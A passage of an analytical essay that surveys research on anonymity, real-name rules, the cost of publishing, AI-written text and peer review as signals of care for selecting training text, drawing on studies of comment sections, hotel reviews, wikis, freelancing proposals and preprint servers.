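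Moore and colleagues conclude that selection played little part in the overall improvement, but their figures don't rule out a larger one. They estimate that the average across all commenters rose by about 0.6, and 0.24 is less than half of that. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because 0.24 covers only the jump at the time of the change, and scores kept rising slightly afterwards.

Complexity fell when the site moved to Facebook names, though the scores should have risen again if connectedness made people more careful. But Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 people across this change, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture on the site. Because these people were already exposed, the new rule mostly changed their audience. Their comments could now reach their friends, and everyone around them was using a Facebook name too.

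Moore and colleagues suspect that people argue less when they are partly writing for friends who already agree with them. They cite a 2018 study by Rossini, who found that people were 80% less likely to give reasons for their opinions on Facebook than on news sites. They admit this explanation is speculative. They also don't know whether the site changed its moderation at the same time, which could account for some of the pattern.

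None of this measures accuracy. Suppose someone in a thread about tirzepatide writes, "Perhaps it cures diabetes permanently, because I believe it rebuilds the pancreas." The comment earns points for "perhaps", "because", "believe" and several long words, while the correct reply, "No, it does not", loses points for negation. The program has no information about diabetes, so it can't penalise the false claim.

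The score partly reflects how people argue, which is closer to care than a count of swear words is. By this measure, the site's comments were best when people had durable names but didn't have to show their real ones. A developer who treated every comment without a real name as unaccountable would rate those comments too low.

### Aggression under real names

If people restrain themselves under their real names because they fear disapproval, the restraint should disappear when the audience approves of aggression. Petitions are a good place to test this, because most people who read a petition's comments agree with the petition.

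Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions at the German site openPetition. Everyone who signed had to give the site a name and address, but could choose whether other readers saw the name or only a postcode. All the commenters were therefore traceable, if they gave their real details, and differed only in connectedness. About 29% hid their names.

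Commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who didn't, measured against a list of 1,481 insults, swear words and expressions of disgust. The difference was greatest on controversial petitions, on those linked to a scandal in the news, and among people who wrote about fairness. Rost and colleagues think these people saw themselves as standing up for a principle. Someone who believes a politician is corrupt has no reason to be ashamed of saying so, and the accusation carries more weight with a name attached.

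The average effect is tiny, roughly 2% (0.02 on a logarithmic scale). The commenters also chose whether to show their names, so the result doesn't show that names changed how they behaved. Perhaps the angriest people were the proudest of their opinions. Rost and colleagues make no causal claim, and they warn that people might behave differently in front of a less friendly audience. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that showing a name makes people gentler wherever they write.

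Some of the aggression may also have been candid. One commenter whose name was visible wrote that they detested the authorities after 67 years of experience. A program that counts hostile words would give this comment a lower score, though it may be what the person really thought.

Comparisons between newspapers have had mixed results. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, a review from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, describes several of them, though it is mainly about whether real names reduce misinformation. Santana compared 11 newspapers in 2014 and judged over 53% of anonymous comments uncivil, against 28.7% of comments under names. But newspapers differ in their readers and moderators, which may explain some of that gap. In Brazil in 2016, researchers found no significant difference in incivility between newspapers' own comment sections and their Facebook pages, but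 more intolerance on Facebook.

Knustad and Johansson tried to reduce this problem by comparing two similar newspapers, The New York Times and The Washington Post. The link between anonymity and toxic comments was "small or tiny", while the difference between the two newspapers was much larger. They suspected moderation was the reason. The Times screened comments with different software, and its moderators highlighted good comments. This suggests that, for choosing training data, the site a comment comes from may be a more useful signal than whether its author gave a name.

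### The economists who thought nobody could trace them

Economics Job Market Rumors is a forum where people exchange news about academic jobs in economics, and many of its posts are abusive. The site gives each poster a four-character username that lasts for a single thread, so nobody can build a reputation. Posters also believed nobody could trace them.

Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024) showed in *Anonymity and Identity Online* that they were wrong. The site created each username by combining the thread's identifier with the poster's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and applying a hash function, a formula that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. It then displayed four characters of the output. The researchers guessed this method and computed the username that every possible IP address would receive in every thread, which took almost 9 quadrillion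 calculations.

A single username still matched about 65,000 addresses, but if one address matched usernames in many threads during the same week, a coincidence was extremely unlikely. This let Ederer and colleagues link 66.1% of roughly 7 million posts to 47,630 addresses. They say one of those addresses almost certainly belonged to the site's administrator, who had once offered a million dollars to anyone who could guess it.

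About 15% of the posts came from university networks, including those of all the top-ranked American universities. A language model trained to detect toxic text flagged 11.8% of posts as toxic, and posts from universities were only slightly less toxic than posts from homes. This undermines the common defence that the abuse comes from people who aren't really economists.

The same profession writes signed journal articles, presumably without racial insults, which suggests a behaviour effect. But an IP address isn't a person, and Ederer and colleagues didn't match posters with their signed work, so the abusive posters could be a minority in each department. Few people used the forum that the American Economic Association created as an alternative, which is also some sign of selection.

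Anonymity can't fully explain the forum's toxicity. The forum had a larger share of toxic posts than 69% of the 1,000 most popular sections of Reddit, where people also mostly write under invented names. This fits the social identity (SIDE) account of anonymous groups, since the forum's customs were unusually bad.

*Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (2025) describes the forum as a place to gather information as well as one with a toxic culture. A developer who excluded the whole site would remove the insults but also lose the job news, and perhaps some complaints about powerful economists that nobody would make under their own name.

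Tracing people no longer requires a mistake in a site's design. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers collected the Reddit profiles of 25 academics whose identities they knew, removed names and paper titles, and asked an AI agent to identify each person. It identified 13 correctly, got five wrong and declined to answer for seven. Of 36 people from a software careers forum, it identified only nine, probably because their posts contained fewer distinctive details, and got one wrong. The samples are small, and people who let their identity slip may be easier to find than most, but the results show that people can be traced through what they write even if a site promises anonymity.

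In March 2020 Naver, South Korea's largest portal, began to show readers the past comments of anyone who commented on its news articles. A long public history helps readers judge whether to trust a nickname, but it also gives strangers more clues about who is behind it. If Naver's commenters became more polite after the change, it would be hard to tell whether they cared about their nicknames' reputations or feared that being identified would hurt their own.

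For training data, the relevant risk is the one authors perceived when they wrote. Posts already on the economists' forum didn't become more careful when researchers worked out how to trace them. Text from people who now expect a language model to identify them may be more careful and less candid, even if it appears on the same site under the same kind of username.

### Lies under real names

Researchers in these cases counted swear words, slanderous phrases, toxic posts and words like "because", but did not check whether the comments were true. Supporters of real-name rules often assume that honesty improves along with politeness, since a named person has a reputation to lose.

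*Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that where politics is bitterly divided, a named person may also improve their reputation by spreading a falsehood. People often share stories without deciding whether they are true, and their own side may forgive a false story that attacks the other side. Content that expresses moral outrage is also shared more widely. One study of over 500,000 tweets found that each additional word expressing both emotion and moral judgment increased sharing by about 20%.

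Someone who writes a popular lie under a real name can collect the rewards, such as media appearances or job offers. On an app where nobody has a lasting identity, the writer would struggle even to prove they wrote it. A lasting pseudonym falls in between, because its owner can gain followers on one site but would find it harder to build a career from them.

The review pieces this argument together from research on outrage and sharing, and it doesn't cite any direct comparison of how often named and anonymous people lie. Still, the argument shows a weakness in using accountability as a signal of honesty. A commentator who spreads a false story under her own name risks her reputation, but she may get a better job if her audience wanted to hear the story.

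## How the cost of publishing selects authors

Every author weighs, in some form, what they could gain by publishing against what they could lose, as a commentator does when deciding whether to spread a popular lie. The cost of publishing is part of that comparison, and it deters some people from publishing at all. Whether this improves a collection of text depends on whom the cost deters.

### Spence's condition

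In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a cost helps an observer tell people apart only if it is higher for the people the observer wants to keep out. His main example was education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful but able people find studying easier. They will then study for a salary that wouldn't tempt anyone else to, so employers can identify them by their degrees. If studying were equally hard for everybody, a degree would only show who wanted the job most or could afford the fees.

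A small model applies this to publishing. An author publishes if

b − c − pL > 0

where b is the benefit of publishing, c is the publication cost, p is the chance that someone punishes the author for carelessness, and L is what the punishment would cost. Careful authors face no pL. The term pL is therefore a measure of accountability, and it's the only part of the formula that treats careful and careless authors differently.

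| Author | b | c | pL | Result | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Careless and accountable (p = 0.3, L = 20) | 8 | 5 | 6 | −3 | No |
| Careless and unaccountable | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Accountable propagandist | 50 | 5 | 6 | 39 | Yes |
| Careful volunteer | 4 | 5 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Careless and accountable, once writing is cheap | 8 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.9 | Yes |

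Without accountability, careless and careful authors get the same result from publishing, so any cost high enough to stop one also stops the other. Publication cost alone sorts people by how much they want to publish. It can deter spammers, who may earn a fraction of a penny per message, but propagandists can meet it without much trouble. It also deters volunteers, such as a Mumsnet user who has a real side effect to report but no reason to spend an afternoon on it.

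Cost and accountability can also deter an author together when neither would alone. The careless author's benefit of 8 exceeds the cost of 5 and the expected punishment of 6 separately, but not their sum of 11. If the cost of writing falls to 0.1, the same expected punishment no longer deters this author. The volunteer also benefits from the lower cost, with a net gain of 4 − 0.1 = 3.9.

The model makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that careful authors are never punished, although an employee who publishes an unwelcome truth may face the same pL of 6 as a careless author. The second is that c is the same for everyone. At a journal whose reviewers catch errors, careless authors have a higher c because they face more rejections and delays. This difference would satisfy Spence's condition without any punishment after publication.

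All of this concerns who writes, not what a language model learns from the text.

### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

Hotel owners have a reason to praise their own hotel and criticize nearby competitors. In 2011, anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used this difference to estimate how common fake reviews were, comparing the two sites' reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized to large American cities.

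A simple comparison of the two sites would be misleading. The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, and one- and two-star reviews made up about 25% of its reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. This could mean that rivals were sabotaging each other on TripAdvisor, or that TripAdvisor attracted fussier travellers.

Mayzlin and colleagues instead asked which hotels had the most to gain from cheating and the least to lose. One company in their data, Archon Hospitality, owned 41 hotels. A fake review would help only one of them, but if TripAdvisor caught an Archon employee, the penalty could affect all 41. A large owner therefore has a larger L in the model. In a similar case in Ireland, an executive at one hotel in the Lynch Hotel Group solicited positive reviews, and TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

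If owners respond to L, small owners' hotels should have suspiciously many five-star reviews on TripAdvisor compared with Expedia, and their neighbours should have suspiciously many bad ones. Mayzlin and colleagues found both patterns. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two.

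Unlike most research on real-name rules, this study is about honesty, but it doesn't identify particular reviews as fake. Its estimates depend on the assumption that the two sites' users don't differ in how much they like small independent hotels or the neighbors of those hotels. L may not fully explain the results, because a small owner who runs the hotel keeps the profits and so also has a larger b.

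It's also hard to say which part of Expedia's rule deterred fake reviews. Booking a night costs money, but it also requires a credit card, which makes the reviewer traceable to the site, so the rule raises both c and p. Figures that Mayzlin and colleagues mention suggest that both could matter. People advertised hotel reviews on Fiverr for $5 each, a small fraction of the price of most hotel rooms, and a cosmetic surgery company paid $300,000 in 2009 to settle claims that it had faked reviews of itself.

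A developer could reasonably trust Expedia's reviews more than TripAdvisor's on whether a hotel is good. But the average hotel had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor, and a guest who booked by telephone and found mould in the bathroom could report it only on TripAdvisor.

### Wikis that began to require accounts

Creating an account on a wiki, a website that its readers can edit, takes about a minute. Users can invent a name and later replace it with another, so requiring an account to edit adds a little effort but very little accountability. The model predicts that this requirement will deter people who care little about contributing, whether their edits are good or bad.

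Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, examined 136 wikis hosted on Wikia (now Fandom) that suddenly stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. They compared activity just before and just after each change, which made it less likely that a slow trend in a wiki's popularity explained any difference.

The share of low-quality edits fell sharply, but most of the edits the rule prevented were of higher quality. To see how both can be true, suppose a wiki gets 1,000 edits a week, of which 200 are vandalism, and the rule prevents 160 of the bad edits and 320 of the 800 good ones. Vandalism falls from 20% of edits to under 8%. Anyone looking only at the remaining edits would see a great improvement, but the wiki has lost twice as many good edits as bad ones.

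Wikipedia has for years resisted requiring editors to register, even though unregistered editors are responsible for as much as 97% of its vandalism, by one estimate that Hill and Shaw cite. That estimate doesn't measure how many unregistered editors are vandals, so it isn't enough to settle whether Wikipedia should require registration.

The model didn't predict that people who already had accounts would also contribute less, even though the rule added almost no work for them. Hill and Shaw think unregistered edits prompt established members to contribute, since a member may see a clumsy new paragraph and improve the whole page. If so, an author's benefit from writing depends partly on what other people write, and excluding low-effort contributions can reduce the number of careful ones.

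The measure of quality is rough. In their predictions, Hill and Shaw treat an edit as unwanted if someone later removed it, which catches vandalism but misses a wrong date that nobody notices. Fixing a comma may also count as a good edit, though losing such edits does little harm. Still, the result is in the direction one would expect from a cost that falls on everybody equally.

### Paying for a badge

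The social network X, formerly Twitter, once gave a blue tick to prominent accounts whose identity it had checked. It now sells the tick as part of a monthly subscription. The fee raises c but does little to change p or L, apart from whatever the company learns from a payment card.

Nothing in the model suggests that paying accounts are more accurate. Someone selling counterfeit weight-loss injections might recover the fee from one customer, while a patient who wants to mention a side effect has little reason to pay. Subscribers may therefore include more people who post for profit or influence, both experts and frauds.

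To compare the accuracy of X accounts with and without ticks, researchers could take random posts on the same subjects from both groups, match the accounts by audience size, and check the claims. Counting how many popular falsehoods come from accounts with ticks wouldn't be enough, because X gives subscribers' posts greater prominence and researchers notice the false posts that many people see. Even with a fairer comparison, a developer would need to know when each post appeared, since a tick used to mean that the company had checked the account holder and later came to mean that the account holder had paid.

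### Job applications after ChatGPT

Effort is a better candidate than a fee for Spence's kind of signal. A thoughtful letter takes less effort for someone who understands the subject, so writing one is harder for the people one wants to keep out. This works only as long as producing such a letter takes effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it fitted the job. Proposals copied almost entirely from the same person's earlier ones got no credit for fit. The study measured effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying, which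 it took from the site's records.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. Proposals that took longer to write scored higher, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person. Among the people employers hired, each extra point on the 18-point scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant had spent only about a minute and a half, so even a very small effort can be informative.

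By 2024 the advantage of a better proposal had fallen from $26 to $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the freelancer would do the job well. The later sample of hired freelancers was smaller, but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. In April 2023 the site had introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower. Perhaps people who took longer were replacing the tool's tailored phrases with their own words.

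Time spent still predicted a good result in 2024, almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer recognise conscientious freelancers from their writing. The freelancer's reputation score on the site, which depends mostly on past performance, also continued to predict five-star results. This is encouraging for accountability as a signal, since three years of satisfied customers are harder to produce than a good letter, which a new applicant can generate in seconds.

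However, reputation can't replace all the information in the letters. Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Characteristics such as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that they inferred with the model. This inference relies on the proposals and on the assumption that abler people find good ones easier to write, so the 3% is less certain than the observed fall from $26 to $15.

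Unlike most training text, a job application has one reader, who will soon find out whether the writer can do the work. Employers began giving less weight to good proposals within months of ChatGPT's release. A developer choosing training documents gets no such feedback and might keep favoring polished writing for much longer.

### Scientific papers after ChatGPT

Scientists used to need a long time to write a clear but intricate paper, so such a paper was a sign, though a very imperfect one, that they had also taken care over the research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three large collections between January 2018 and June 2024.

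To find out who was using language models, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looked for later abstracts whose wording resembled the rewritten versions. After an author's first such abstract, their output rose compared with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using a model. The increase was 36% on arXiv (used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists), 53% on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% on the social science site SSRN.

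The increases were largest for people who had probably found writing in English hardest. Output rose by 43% on arXiv and by about 89% on the other two sites among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. The increase ranged from 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. In the model, some of these extra papers come from the careful volunteer, for whom publishing used to take too much effort.

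Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a journal or conference as a stand-in for quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers written with a model's help. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

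Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Someone about to post several papers has more chances to trigger the detector, which could exaggerate the rise in output, and authors who heavily edit a model's draft may escape detection. Reviewers may also have recognised machine-written prose and marked it down for that reason, and the reversal would then partly reflect their tastes. The data end before models could do much of the research as well as write it up.

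Even so, the result is a problem for any quality filter that rewards sophisticated prose. Such prose was associated with better work in one group of papers and worse work in the other, and the filter cannot directly detect which group a document belongs to. The "cognitive complexity" score from the Huffington Post study has a similar weakness. In 2013 a commenter who wrote "because" and "perhaps" had probably thought of a reason and a doubt, but a language model adds such words without any effort from anyone.

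### arXiv's two papers a month

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new rule, says that before AI there was a "practical limit" to how fast people could produce independent papers. The site's volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who went far beyond it. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to about double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then two years to about double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

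On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit but papers submitted by a co-author do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a mathematicians' social network, pointed out. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have had an effect, since October might have been even busier without it, and it could not have stopped growth in the number of people who submit one or two papers.

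However, a cap has the same fault as a flat fee when used to select careful authors. It blocks a third paper but makes the first two no harder to post, so a careless researcher can still post two generated papers every month, while a careful one with three finished papers must wait. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post drafted with the help of the AI model Claude, objects that the rule ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Someone with AI tools and automated equipment may now honestly go from question to result in days, so high output is weaker evidence of carelessness than it was.

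The cap makes more sense as an attempt to keep p from falling. If moderators have too many papers to read, they are less likely to catch any given careless one. arXiv has also tried to increase L. In May 2026, Cole (2026) reported for 404 Media that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI "slop".

In the model, once c has fallen to 0.1, the expected punishment must exceed 7.9 to stop the careless author. If arXiv catches 30% of careless papers, L must rise from 20 to just over 26, which a year's ban might achieve. If it catches 1%, L must exceed 790. The ban's effect therefore depends on the catch rate, and one critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) welcomed the idea of less bad work but questioned whether enforcement could keep up with the volume of submissions.

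In November 2025, SocArXiv, a smaller site for social science, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that this was partly to relieve moderators and partly to encourage those authors to go elsewhere. The policy reduced the number of submissions, but it excluded careful papers about testing AI models along with careless ones.

### What a date says about effort

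A well-written page from 2015 is evidence that somebody spent time on it, but a page with the same words from 2026 may have been generated from a one-sentence prompt. A quality filter must give both pages the same score, even though they support different conclusions about the author.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all authors are careful, and that in 2015, 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones produced polished text. A polished document then had an 80% chance of coming from a careful author. Now suppose language models raise those figures to 95% and 90%. The chance falls to 51%, so polish is almost useless as evidence of care. If easier writing also attracts careless authors until they outnumber careful ones by two to one, the chance falls to 35%.

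This changed gradually. On Freelancer.com, the value of a good proposal began to fall after November 2022 and fell further after April 2023. Other kinds of writing presumably changed at their own pace. Dates on web pages can also mislead, because a site may rewrite an old article with a language model and keep the original date.

Older text isn't necessarily honest, either. The propagandist in the model was willing to bear a cost of 5 to publish long before the cost fell to 0.1, and many lies that took considerable money or effort to produce predate ChatGPT. An early date only makes it more likely that a person put in the effort visible in the text. A developer who preferred older documents for that reason would also lose recent knowledge. Tirzepatide, for example, first went on sale in 2022, so nearly everything patients have written about it dates from the period when good prose became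 easy to produce.

Some costs have fallen much less than the cost of writing. An Expedia reviewer still had to book a room, and the SURMOUNT-3 article still required a trial. A language model could write an equally fluent report of a trial that never took place, so the cost of a real trial is informative only if somebody checks that it happened. For recent text, records such as a trial registration or a verified booking may therefore be better evidence of the author's effort than the writing.

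## What editors and peer reviewers add to a text

A report of a drug trial can be fluent even if the trial never took place. In science, checking for such problems falls mostly to the editors and reviewers who decide what a journal publishes. An editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who are usually unpaid, and uses their reports to decide whether to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. A developer can often tell from a document's web address that it was peer reviewed, so peer review is one of the easiest signals to use.

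Editors and reviewers could raise the quality of published text by selecting the better manuscripts, improving the ones they select, or making authors take more care before submitting. The difference matters to a developer who has both a journal article and the free draft its authors posted earlier. If editors and reviewers improve manuscripts a lot, the article is the better training text. If they mostly select, the draft is nearly as good. And if authors take more care in advance, even drafts no journal has accepted may be worth having. The evidence in this section is about how publishing conditions affect text, which is only the first of the four things the proposal needs.

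### Picking manuscripts

Judging how well journals select manuscripts requires knowing what happened to the ones they rejected. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, as Phys.org reported in *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014). The three journals rejected 946, of which other journals later published 757. On the whole, editors' and reviewers' judgments predicted how often other researchers would cite a paper. Manuscripts with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations, and those that editors rejected without review received fewer than those that reached reviewers.

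However, the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review. The journals accepted so few manuscripts that they had rejected about 92% of those eventually published. Even if acceptance had nothing to do with later citations, there would be roughly a one in three chance that they had rejected all 14. So the journals showed no sign of skill at spotting the very best papers, but this result isn't evidence that they tended to reject them either.

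Citations also depend on where a paper appears. More people read The Lancet than a minor journal, so its papers should collect more citations even if its editors picked them at random. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* avoids much of this problem by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journal that finally published them. On average, the rejected manuscripts received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in that journal. Later readers apparently agreed with the editors who had rejected these manuscripts.

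Another approach is to have two groups of reviewers judge the same manuscripts independently. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this with 166 papers in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the conference, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the two committees disagreed on 43 papers and that each would have accepted only about half of the other's choices.

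The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with an expected 35.1% had both accepted papers at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, and of those that one rejected, the other accepted 14.9%. A paper accepted once was therefore over three times as likely to be accepted by a second committee as a paper rejected once, so acceptance is informative but very noisy. These figures slightly overstate agreement because they count 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as rejections by both committees. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6%.

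Stricter selection would not have helped. One committee recommended 29 papers for the conference's highest honours and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only three. A developer who gave extra weight to prize-winning papers would mostly be rewarding luck or one committee's taste.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the reviewers. They split each score into the part that all reviewers of a paper share, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper:

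score = shared quality + leniency + personal opinion

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, half of the variation in a typical reviewer's scores came from personal opinion. The shared half isn't necessarily correct, since reviewers can share a prejudice. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly.

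They also looked up citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. But their conclusion agrees with the medical journals' results, and with the advice to filter web text by removing the worst of it instead of trying to select the best.

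All of these studies except the comparison of committees measure quality by citations. Researchers cite papers for being useful or famous, and sometimes for being wrong, so none of this shows that accepted papers are more often true.

### Improving manuscripts

Preprints let researchers compare a paper before and after review. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* (Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues, 2020) scored 56 preprints from the biology site bioRxiv and their published versions against a checklist. The items included whether the paper named the statistical tests it used, gave exact p-values and described the animals or patients. On average, the preprints reported 67.6% of the applicable items and the published versions 72.3%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.0). In 15 of the 56 pairs, the published version scored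 lower.

The clearest change was in conflict-of-interest statements, which appeared in 46% of the preprints and 84% of the published versions. Journals usually require this statement on a submission form, so the increase may not be due to reviewers. Without that item, the average gain was only 3.3 points. The scorers could also often recognise a journal's layout, which may have led them to score the published versions higher.

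The checklist measures completeness, which is at most one part of care. A paper about a fabricated experiment could get full marks if it reported the dose, the strain of mouse and the exact p-value. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, examined substance more directly by comparing the conclusions in preprint and published abstracts. They found a distinct change in 17.2% of papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of other papers, and most of these changes did not alter the overall conclusion. This could mean that the preprints were sound, or that reviewers missed their errors.

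Specialist checking seems to improve manuscripts more than ordinary review does. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled randomised trials at biomedical journals. Adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, which would move an average manuscript above about 72% of those that had only the usual review. That estimate comes from two trials at one Spanish journal, with 105 manuscripts in total. The scale again measured how well authors described their research, not how good the research was. Giving reviewers a checklist had no clear effect on manuscripts, and training reviewers did not improve their reports.

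If these results hold elsewhere, it would be useful for a developer to know who checked a paper and what they checked, but a web address rarely shows this. Two articles in the same journal look equally well reviewed even if a statistician examined one closely and two colleagues skimmed the other.

There are fewer studies of this kind on editing in journalism. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed people who had been sources for stories in 14 American newspapers. They found at least one error in 61% of local news and feature stories. These stories generally had an editor and an accountable publisher, but Maier had no unedited versions to compare them with, so the editors may have removed many more errors than they left.

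### Care taken in advance

A journal could also improve text that its editors never see, because authors who expect a hard review may not bother to submit weak work. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, built a mathematical model of that decision. Authors have a rough idea of how good their manuscript is, and they submit it to an elite journal only if

v × a > c

where v is the value of publishing there, a is the chance of acceptance, and c is the cost of trying, including the delay if the journal says no. If publication is worth five times the cost, authors with less than a 20% chance stay away. If careers come to depend more on elite journals and publication is worth ten times the cost, the threshold falls to 10% and more weak papers arrive.

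As Spence's condition implies, the threshold keeps weak papers out only if reviewers can recognise them. More accurate reviewing therefore helps in two ways in this model, because authors submit fewer weak papers and reviewers choose better among those submitted.

Authors may have only a very rough idea of how good their own work is, though. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the 2021 experiment, the median author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions. Authors this optimistic will submit many papers that they should have held back. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another was rejected, the author ranked the rejected paper as the better one about a third of the time.

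Still, authors seem to respond to their chances of acceptance. Two committees reviewed each paper in the experiment, which gave it two chances. After the first reviews came out, the withdrawal rate was 45% higher among papers with only one chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the second chance explains the difference, which v × a > c would predict.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the prospect of review makes researchers work more carefully, for example by checking their calculations or running another control experiment. The preprint comparison can't settle this, because most authors who post a biology preprint also hope to publish it in a journal. By the end of 2018, journals had published 49 of the 76 preprints in Carneiro and colleagues' first sample. If those authors had already tidied up their drafts for reviewers, the gain of 4.7 points would understate the effect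 of peer review.

Authors can also prepare for review in ways that make a text worse. Many journals are thought to prefer statistically significant results, and some researchers try several analyses until one passes the usual threshold, a practice called p-hacking. This leaves a suspicious cluster of results just past the threshold. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found such a cluster in manuscripts as first submitted to a journal, so reviewers' choices can't be the whole cause. The cluster was larger among the manuscripts that editors rejected without review, which counts in the editors' favour. One plausible reading is that authors produced what they expected editors and reviewers to want, in which case anticipating review made their texts less honest.

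### The same paper under two names

Many reviewers know whose work they are judging. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters, using a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith had won a Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was early in his career and had 42. Both worked at the same institution. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the version they received named Smith, Inoua or nobody.

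Among reviewers whose invitation had not mentioned an author, the recommendations were:

| Author shown on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| Nobody | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks for whether the data supported the conclusions, though the data were identical.

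A Nobel laureate's finance papers may well be sounder than average, so these reviewers might reasonably have taken the author's name into account if they were short of time. But a developer who treats an author's prominence and a journal's acceptance as separate points in a document's favour will count the prominence twice if it helped to secure the acceptance.

The experiment used only one paper and one extremely famous man. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found only weak signs of bias. Huber and colleagues also found that reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were milder than those who learned his name later. When reviewers knew the name beforehand, which is the more ordinary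 situation, the harm to Inoua was no longer statistically significant, but the benefit to Smith still was.

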